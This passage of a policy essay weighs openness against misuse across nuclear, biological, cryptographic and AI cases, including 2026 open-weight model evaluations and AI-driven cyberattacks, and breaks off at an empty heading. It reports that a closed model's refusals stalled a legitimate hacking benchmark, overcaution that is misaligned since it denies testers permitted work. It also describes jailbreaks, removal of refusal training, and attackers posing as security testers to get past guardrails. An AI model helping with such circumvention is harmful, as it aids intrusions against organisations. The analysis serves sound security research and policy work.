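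Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Cascio's argument. If scientists had published research on enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become more able to destroy each other's cities but hardly any better at protecting their own, because centrifuge designs do not help anyone build better bunkers. The knowledge needed to make a weapon may have almost nothing in common with the knowledge needed to stop it, so Cascio was wrong to infer that knowledge enables the control of these technologies from the fact that they are "knowledge-enabled". For molecular nanotechnology, nobody knows how much the two kinds of knowledge overlap, which is why Bruns would not predict whether open work on active shields would favour defenders.

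Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would also be hard to defend against, because it exploits people rather than machines. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and cannot be patched. Warning the public that any voice or text may be fake could also lead people to distrust what is true.

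Automatic detection is a limited defence. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly so that others could learn to detect such articles. When the team used a detector to filter out the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector was first trained on many of them. Attackers with access to a detector can filter their own articles in the same way. A system that caught every fake voice might have to monitor everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people.

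Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that the defenders are often large technology companies, which employ many AI researchers and may well discover the same insight on their own. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security.

This judgement about AI research in general depends heavily on which misuse one has in mind. It dates from a time when the main worry about language models was fake text. AI models can now find flaws in software too, so part of the danger has moved into software security, where defenders have the best chance.

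### The 1918 influenza genome

The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people. In October 2005 American researchers published the last part of the virus's genome, and a companion paper reported that they had rebuilt the live virus. Ray Kurzweil and Joy objected to the genome's publication in *The New York Times* on October 17. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, they called for scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications. They also wanted "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses, natural or engineered.

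Those who published argued that another pandemic was likely, and that knowing what had made the 1918 virus so deadly would help health officials recognise dangerous new strains and prepare drugs and vaccines. A US government biosecurity advisory board considered the work beforehand and supported publication. The argument seemed urgent that month because H5N1 bird flu had just reached Turkey and Romania, and a United Nations official had estimated that a human pandemic could kill up to 150 million people.

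Attackers would probably not have obtained the genome without its publication. The researchers had spent about ten years piecing it together from the preserved tissue of people who died in the pandemic, including one buried in Alaskan permafrost. Cascio's claim that attackers will get the knowledge anyway therefore does not fit this case well.

Few people could have used the genome in 2005. But other scientists had already made poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002, and genetic engineering tools have become cheaper since. A published genome stays public while the number of people who can use it grows, so a researcher who considers only what attackers can do on the day of publication will underestimate the risk.

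Defenders have better prospects against influenza than against HIV because vaccines and antiviral drugs exist, though producing and distributing a new vaccine takes months. They also face natural viruses, which evolve whether or not anyone publishes. Research that helps against natural pandemics is valuable even if no terrorist ever uses influenza, but the exposure calculation leaves out this benefit.

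This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the researchers should never have studied the virus, but a weaker one to Kurzweil and Joy, who objected to publishing the genome. Influenza laboratories and vaccine makers could have used the genome without everyone else having it, although somebody would have had to decide which laboratories to trust. There is no public record of an attack with the 1918 virus in the 21 years since, but such an attack would be rare under any policy, so the lack of one is little evidence of whether publication was wise.

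### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or a website is genuine. Its designers published everything about it and invited people to break it. It was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, for signatures that would withstand future quantum computers. Entrants publish their designs so that anyone can look for flaws before people start to rely on them.

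The cryptographic method HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when a researcher at Anthropic used the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition. People could still use it securely, but according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), it would no longer be efficient enough to compete.

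Nobody was using HAWK, so publishing the attack put nobody at risk. If a company had developed the scheme in secret and put it into its products, customers would have depended on a weak design until somebody discovered the problem. Of the three cases, this one best supports Cascio's argument, because outsiders checked an open design and found a flaw that its makers had missed.

The human reviewers had also come closer to finding the weakness than the dates suggest. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said three or four earlier attacks had nearly succeeded, and later the same week a person reached results similar to Claude's. Attackers could probably have found the weakness soon without Anthropic's help, so publishing it helped them little.

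In the same case, Anthropic's researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the mathematics behind HAWK, and gave the model mostly non-technical guidance. An attacker with a similar model would not need that expertise either. This success for open design came from Mythos Preview, a model to which Anthropic had restricted access.

Outsiders could also test HAWK's design for years before anyone depended on it, and reading the design gave them nothing they could use to hurt anyone. Many releases, including open model weights, have no such trial period. If researchers break a cryptographic system that people already use, as they did later in 2026, publishing the attack exposes those people until they can replace the system.

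### Finding and fixing software flaws in 2026

Cascio's argument should work best for ordinary software, but AI severely tested that argument in 2026. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the public catalogues had listed more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with AI's help.

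Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which lets security researchers and software makers use its strongest models to look for flaws. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software as of November 2. It had reported 5,087 of them to the volunteers and companies who maintain the programs, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had patched.

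Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's much lower figure of 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck counted only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while Anthropic counted every flaw it knew had a released patch. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Anthropic's higher figure seems the fairer measure of repairs, but it is still only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

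*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, by May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97 of them. By November, the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Some of those reports need no patch but still take maintainers' time. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they checked, but Anthropic sent many other reports to maintainers without that check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of the 34 published so far, the curl project had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed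 nine.

Cascio assumed that the people who find flaws would also repair them. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws reported, but many programs still depend on a few maintainers to assess and handle them. Large companies cope better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Volunteers find it harder to take on more work, and eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

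### Are attackers using the new flaws?

Attackers have exploited only a small share of the security flaws researchers have found. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026, about 1.4% of those found, a share that has stayed stable. Flaws found with AI do not seem unusually useful to attackers. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI, or 1.3%.

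Even if the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4%, attacks can still increase, because doubling the number of flaws doubles the number exploited. Other counts show slower growth. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, a monthly increase of about two thirds. All these figures cover only detected attacks, and attackers have had little time to use the most recent discoveries. On this evidence, exploitation is growing, but probably no faster than discovery.

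The timing of the attacks is less favorable to openness. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to flaws that were already public and had a patch, rather than to ones that only attackers knew about. They think attackers may be using AI to work out from patches and announcements how to exploit the flaws. In VulnCheck's data, the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company CrowdStrike found that when someone had published a working demonstration of an attack, 88% of the attacks using it began within 48 hours.

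Publishing a patch therefore helps attackers as well as defenders. The day count in the worked example should run until people have installed the defence, not just until somebody has written it. A company that updates its systems overnight gains from publication, while a hospital that takes three months may be worse off than before the announcement.

Keeping software flaws secret is also becoming less useful. Between September 8 and November 2, Glasswing findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. Some may be cases of Anthropic finding the same flaw more than once, but VulnCheck had warned that other people would find the same flaws if the reports sat for too long. If defenders can rediscover a hidden flaw with AI, attackers can too with similar models, some of which are free to download. AI therefore weakens the case against publishing a software flaw, because attackers are more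 likely to find it anyway, but it also lets less skilled attackers use what researchers publish.

Stenberg has responded by dividing curl's reports according to how much damage a flaw could do. Since October 26, people have had to report minor and medium flaws in public, where more volunteers can help assess and fix them. They still report serious flaws to the project in private. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below the serious level, so most of this work can now happen in the open, much as Cascio wanted.

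## What has misuse of openly released AI models shown?

Joy and Cascio had to argue about misuse in the abstract, because nobody had yet released the kind of technology they feared. Developers have since published the weights of many capable AI models, and by autumn 2026 criminals and state-backed hackers were using some of these models to break into companies and government agencies. The evidence on biology comes from tests rather than attacks, so we can learn much less from it about Joy's worst fear.

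### How released weights differ from a published paper

Released weights are a working system that anyone with a powerful enough computer can start using the same day, whereas a paper only describes a system.

Most of a developer's safeguards do not come with a downloaded model. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and ban users. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) warned that users could also train a released model further and give it dangerous abilities. A safety test before release therefore covers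 only the developer's version, and people may end up using a modified one.

Release also has no "undo" function, as Seger and colleagues put it. If the developer fixes a flaw in a later version, people can keep using the old one, and anyone exploiting the flaw has good reason to do so.

Withdrawing an openly released tool does little to stop its spread, as two hacking tools show, although both are ordinary open-source programs rather than model weights. Artex is a program that directs an AI model through the stages of a computer attack. Its developer published it in August 2026, said in October that malicious actors had abused it, and eventually took it down. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 Artex control consoles exposed on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some may belong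 to legitimate security testers, and counting by internet address can count one user twice, but the program clearly kept spreading. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company ThreatBook ended the open version of the second tool, CyberStrikeAI, after attackers abused it, but that other people's copies are still available.

### How to measure marginal risk

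All this makes misuse of open weights easier, but it doesn't show how much harm they add beyond what people could already do, which is their marginal risk. Researchers can measure this by giving similar groups of people the same task, or a harmless substitute if the real task would be dangerous. One group uses ordinary internet search, another also has a closed model with its normal safeguards, and a third has the open model.

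In an invented example with 100 people in each group, 20 succeed with search, 26 with the closed model and 32 with the open one. The open model adds 12 percentage points over search but only six over the closed model. Six points is the better estimate of what opening the model contributes, because people could already buy the closed one.

But a study of this size could not establish that figure. Chance alone would often produce a six-point difference between two groups of 100. Researchers would need roughly 900 people in each group to reliably detect a real difference of that size. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean that the model adds little, or that the study was too small to tell.

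Estimates of the risk a new open model adds also depend on the baseline. A developer who compares it only with the previous model will usually find that it adds little risk, but ten such releases in a row could together add a lot.

The two most detailed government tests of 2026 used AI models working alone instead of groups of people. Such tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, and they compare open models directly with closed ones. But without people or a search-only group, they measure what a model can do rather than how much a person gains from having it.

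### Tests of hacking ability

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well. The first test consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that needed only a general technical background to ones meant for people with at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

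The second test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results probably overstate what either model could do against a well-guarded target.

AISI also found that, at advertised prices, one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For $850 an attacker could make ten attempts with Opus or about 700 with V4-Pro, so V4-Pro would produce about seven times as many successful attacks even if it succeeded only a tenth as often. Repeated attempts don't help if the model cannot do one of the steps at all, and V4-Pro got less far than the closed models. But many attackers need only one poorly protected victim out of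 thousands, and a cheap model may be more useful to them than a more capable one.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar estimate of GLM-5.2's ability. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's hacking skills level with those of Opus 4.6, released in February. In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview.

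The gap in those scores is a misleading guide to misuse, because CAISI ran the closed models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish their hacking benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack. People who run the weights themselves can also remove any refusals the model has.

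An attacker must therefore often choose between a strong model that refuses and a weaker one that complies. For someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards, the open model can add a lot of risk even though it is months behind. The safeguards on closed models also fail fairly often. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of "universal jailbreaks", inputs that generally defeat a model's refusals, in models from xAI and Google. Those companies can at least repair their models once they learn of the problem.

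### Tests of biological misuse

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, so a long, confident answer full of mistakes could score highly.

To make a weapon, someone with a correct answer would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, and a test of written answers cannot measure how much a model would help with that. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 also refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks has the same limitation. These findings show that open models present fewer barriers, but not that a person with one would get further than a person with a search engine.

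Specialised biological tools raise a similar problem. BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high misuse potential. This figure is a judgement about what people could do with the tools, and it can't replace a trial that compares people with and without them.

The marginal risk in biology is therefore much less certain than in hacking. But Joy feared that even a first attack could be disastrous, which is a reason to take the weak evidence seriously.

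### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on December 3, 2026 by AI researcher and author Sebastian Raschka, is the most recent general comparison of open and closed models. For each major open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of general ability. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the best closed models had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

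The lag depends on when one measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag will keep growing by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the frontier than measured.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 led the open models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the result on October 23, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

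| Measure | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Barry, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

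AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models got closer to the frontier in the year to July. Epoch's higher figure comes from a different set of tests, so it doesn't necessarily mean that open models have since fallen further behind.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. While only closed models have a new ability, their owners can watch for misuse and give defenders access first. Defenders can then find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without safeguards.

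But they have to finish the repairs in time. About seven months into Project Glasswing, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch. Seven months is about as long as the longer estimates of the lag.

The next test of this preparation time may already have begun. On December 1 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range AISI has built, and that the NCSC wanted organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours. The strongest models in AISI's tests have consistently been closed. If these two are also closed, and open models keep trailing by four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a model with similar abilities between about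 April and July 2027. But AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the largest recent jumps on the same schedule.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that as of September 22 nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, although a wave of them had been expected.

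This had changed by November 13, when the FBI issued an alert about Artex (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). Criminals and state-backed groups were using the program against governments and dozens of industries around the world. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Investigators linked Artex to attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions, and Microsoft said that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used it against the software company ConnectWise.

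Eleven days later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the wide availability of hacking frameworks like Artex, combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But the NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that basic good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect.

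The NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that had previously been out of reach. This is the best support in the 2026 record for the view that open models add little risk. However, the NCSC based its judgement on the incidents it handled and had no comparison group of attackers without AI. The FBI concluded, more worryingly, that Artex let people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once.

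The two agencies may both be right, because they had different people in mind. Experienced criminals already knew how to do these things and mainly gained speed, while beginners gained the ability to do them at all. A study of marginal risk therefore has to specify whose abilities it is comparing.

An attack can also add significant harm even if its victim could have prevented it. Many organisations had neglected basic security for years without much trouble, since no human attacker had the time to look for every mistake. The NCSC observed that a forgotten key could once have gone unnoticed for years, while an AI system might find it in minutes. Attackers that are persistent and cheap to run make old weaknesses much more dangerous, even if they never discover a new one.

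The attacks also suggest that the lag gives only limited protection. The FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which it said balanced ability and low cost well. They had little need for the strongest open model. A delay of several months protects against new abilities, but it did not help much against attackers who wanted to do familiar things more cheaply.

### Did the attackers need open models?

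Artex works with any model, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common in the attackers' copies of it, partly because they were cheap and showed no guardrails when attackers presented the work as security testing. Several of these models have open weights, but the attackers may not have needed the weights. They may have run DeepSeek's models on their own computers or paid for an online service. If they paid DeepSeek for access, a closed model with the same price and the same weak safeguards would have worked just as well, and DeepSeek could have banned them.

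Some attackers used closed models. The NCSC named illegal resellers as an alternative to open models, and Amazon found groups with links to China stealing the credentials that customers use to access AI models. The groups then used the stolen access to run AI systems that searched for more credentials. An operation like this doesn't require open weights, but it does require a steady supply of victims, and a provider that notices the theft can cancel the credentials.

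Open weights matter most to attackers who would otherwise lose their access. Nobody can ban these attackers or see their requests, and they don't have to keep stealing new accounts. Open weights probably also keep prices down, because many companies can offer the same model. If every open model had disappeared in September, some of the autumn's attackers would have moved to stolen or resold access to closed models, and some would have given up. The published evidence doesn't show how many would have done each, so it isn't enough to estimate the marginal risk reliably.

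The open release of Artex itself is easier to blame. Attackers had to download it, or a copy of it, whichever AI model they connected to it. Some could have used another framework, since the NCSC listed five others, but the episode is at least as much a warning about open attack software as about open weights.

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has focused on non-state groups. Its *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project to map how malicious actors could obtain AI and to examine whether existing arms control and non-proliferation arrangements could help. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, November 2026) examines the growing risk of open-source AI spreading to malicious non-state groups and why policy has not kept pace.

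The autumn attacks partly support this concern. Amazon thought that tools like Artex let small groups run several intrusions at once, on a scale they could not have managed before. But state-backed hackers used the same free program, so small groups were not the only ones to benefit. Arms control would also be an awkward model for a response, because inspectors could hardly look for every copy of a file as they look for centrifuges. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks controls can still work after developers have lost control of their weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

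### Have open models helped defenders?

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's closed models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web. Without more detail about what GLM-5.2 did, it is hard to say whether another model would have done the job equally well.

Security teams have good reasons to prefer open weights. They can run the model privately, without sending evidence of a break-in to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model during an investigation. Refusals also hinder legitimate work. SaferAI's testers could not complete their benchmark because Opus 4.7 kept refusing, and a company testing its own defences may have the same difficulty.

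Other firms have released open models made for defence. Cisco's Antares models look for vulnerabilities in code, and Mistral's Shieldstral screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Open release has also helped outside safety research. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work, requires access to the weights. Bostrom hoped that openness would let outsiders correct a developer's optimism, and the tests of GLM-5.2 are a modest example of this. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and published an unflattering assessment of the safeguards without depending on Z.ai for access.

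Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Papadatos has the stronger argument for now. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said in September that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, who could not yet rely on automated defence. If automated defences improve, Delangue may prove right about the organisations that can afford to run them.

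### How well has the 2023 forecast held up?

Seger and colleagues wrote before any of these models existed, so their warnings can serve as a forecast. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm for most software and most AI, but doubted this would last. They expected some highly capable models of the near future to be too dangerous to open, at least at first.

Their technical predictions have held up well. They said users would be able to disable the safeguards on open models, and AISI and CAISI still consider this true three years later. They also said nobody would be able to undo a release, and the spread of Artex after its removal illustrates this.

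The prediction that openness would increasingly favour attackers has weaker support. Seger and colleagues argued that flaws in AI models are slow to find and hard to fix, and that fixes may never reach everyone who uses a model. The rise in attacks since September is consistent with their argument. But attackers mostly exploited old, fixable flaws in ordinary computer systems, and they also had access to closed models. The evidence so far fits a temporary advantage for attackers about as well as a permanent one.

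The most serious part of the forecast remains untested. Seger and colleagues used "extreme risk" to mean significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. The FBI's alert mainly described attackers exploring computer systems and stealing data, which can be very damaging but falls well short of that definition. The forecast gave no date or precise threshold, so its supporters can always say the dangerous model has yet to arrive. They have a fair point, since the strongest open models are still months behind the closed ones that worry the NCSC most.

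Seger and colleagues also thought that a model too dangerous to release at first might become safe to open once society had adapted. The lag already provides a crude version of this delay. GLM-5.2 made February's level of hacking ability freely available in June, so defenders had four months to prepare. But the length of the delay depended on how quickly Z.ai caught up, not on when hospitals and software maintainers would be ready.

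## Does openness make an AI race more dangerous, or power less concentrated?

Publishing AI research could be dangerous even if nobody misused it, because it could intensify the race between developers, which worried Bostrom. He also took seriously the main counterargument, that a developer far ahead of everyone else could gain far too much power.

### How openness could take away the chance to pause

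AI developers differ in their algorithms, code, data and computing power. If they all publish their algorithms and code, they will differ only in data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the front.

Bostrom was mainly concerned with the last stage of a race to build AI at or above the human level. Developers may be unable to do some of the work of controlling such a system until they have built the rest of it, because the right safeguards could depend on how that system works. He imagined a case in which this work takes six months. A leader who is nine months ahead can do it with three months to spare. If publication has cut the lead to three months, a rival who skips the work will overtake the leader halfway through.

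Other safeguards might make the AI itself perform worse. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could use the slow version until researchers found a safeguard that slowed the AI less or the main powers agreed on rules, but a developer with a close rival would lose its lead by doing so.

A larger field is also more likely to contain a reckless developer. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is 27% with three rivals and 88% with twenty. Twenty developers would also find it harder to agree on a pause.

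Bostrom accepted that openness might do little harm in the early years. If advanced AI is far off, what a laboratory publishes today would probably spread before the last stage of development anyway, so a project could start open and close later. Cascio's advice was therefore safer in 2002 than it is now, when companies use their own AI models to help build the next ones.

In late 2026 Anthropic tried a small version of the pause. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next frontier model, to allow more work on security and alignment. Anthropic's lead was small. On its own capability index, its best public model scored 179.4 and OpenAI's scored 176.4, and the comparison favoured Anthropic because it had tested its own models with their best internal settings. Anthropic's unreleased models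 had gained about ten points between August and November, so at that pace a three-point lead is roughly a month of progress.

A developer with a close rival can evidently still pause in some cases. But this pause was short and applied to a single training run, and Anthropic already had a stronger model in reserve. Bostrom was worried about a much longer pause at a moment when giving up the lead might be irreversible.

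### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier put the argument into mathematical form. It models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

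A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility to the other teams. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. It is easiest to work out when the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Suppose they all choose the same *s*, and one of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount. Each unit it cuts raises its chance of winning by 1/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *es* to it. But the cut also makes its own AI less safe, which matters in the 1/*n* of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

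*s* = *μ*/(*ne*)

or full safety, if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*. With *μ* set at 1, it looks like this:

| Number of teams | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 75% | 88% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk here. But if each team knows only its own capability and hostility is very low, adding a third team can reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two and so can be more cautious.

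*Racing to the precipice* reports a finding it describes as surprising: the more the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. If two fully hostile teams with *μ* at 2 know neither team's capability, they choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the average risk is 33%, since a team that learns it is weak takes more risk to make up for it. If both know both capabilities, the average risk is 42%. As in Bostrom's nine-month example, the leader can then take only as much care over safety as its lead allows, so two teams that know they are level will abandon safety almost completely.

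Two kinds of openness therefore raise the risk in this model. Publishing algorithms makes the teams' capabilities more equal, which in effect lowers *μ*. If *μ* falls from 2 to 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50% for two fully hostile teams that know nothing about either team's capabilities. Publishing capabilities lets each team see where it stands, which can be harmful even if nobody learns how to build anything.

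These results rest on the strong assumption that the first AI decides everything, so a team that comes second has no later chance to compete. They also assume that safety always slows a team down, although in practice customers may prefer a reliable product. In addition, they assume that each team chooses once, that teams cannot negotiate or inspect one another, and that nobody outside the race can punish a careless team. Finally, they assume that sharing safety methods has no effect, though it could let every team be safer at the same speed.

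The model also treats hostility as fixed, but openness might change it. Bostrom thought that developers who expected to share in the benefits of AI even if they lost would have less reason to put speed before safety. In the formula, halving *e* exactly cancels the effect of halving *μ*, so a credible promise to share the benefits could make up for a tighter race. But Bostrom pointed out that a project that can close whenever it likes has not committed itself to sharing anything. Starting open with a plan to close later would therefore give up much of this advantage.

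### Would developers share their work anyway?

The race model does not explain why a team would publish. Scientists often publish even though a rival may use the result to beat them to the next one. The philosophers Michael Strevens and Remco Heesen have each modelled why.

In Strevens's model, research groups compete for a discovery, and the first to make it gets all the credit. Suppose group A would need six months on average and group B a year, and each group's daily chance of success stays constant. A has a two-thirds chance of being first. If they share what they know and both become twice as fast, A's chance is still two thirds, and the discovery comes sooner. Both groups do better by agreeing to share everything than by sharing nothing.

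The agreement breaks down if sharing helps one group more than the other. If both groups would need four months after sharing, A's chance of being first would fall to one half. A would then want to keep its work secret, and B would have no reason to share alone.

The scientists in Heesen's model have no agreement with each other. They work through a project in stages, and whoever publishes a stage first gets the credit for it. Suppose two equally good scientists face two equally hard stages, each worth half the credit, and one of them has just finished the first. If she publishes, she gets 0.5 at once and an even chance of the other 0.5, which averages 0.75. If she keeps quiet, she can start the second stage while her rival is still on the first, and she has an even chance of finishing it in time to claim all the credit. Otherwise, her rival publishes the first stage, and she has only an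 even chance of getting the credit for the second. Keeping quiet therefore earns her 0.625 on average, so she should publish.

Secrecy becomes the better strategy if most of the credit comes at the end. If the first stage is worth 0.1 and the second 0.9, publishing earns an average of 0.55 and secrecy earns 0.725. Heesen's argument for sharing covers cases where credit is proportional to difficulty, or where early stages earn more credit relative to their difficulty than later ones.

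A race to build human-level AI looks more like the second example, since the team that finishes may gain far more than anyone who contributed along the way. AI companies already earn a great deal from each intermediate model, but they do so by selling access, which doesn't require explaining how they built the model.

Strevens's model could fit a little better if no developer knew who was ahead, because each might then agree to share without thinking it was the likely loser. That is hard to imagine in AI, where leaders of ambitious laboratories tend to believe they will win and public rankings give them a fair idea of where they stand.

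Sharing safety research looks more promising in both models. If a safety method makes every developer's AI less dangerous without making anyone much faster, sharing it barely changes who wins, and a developer that cares at all about disaster benefits when its rivals' AI is safer. Some safety results also improve capability, and a leader would have a motive to withhold those. Even so, self-interested developers could plausibly agree to share most of their safety work while keeping their other methods secret.

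### Who would hold the power?

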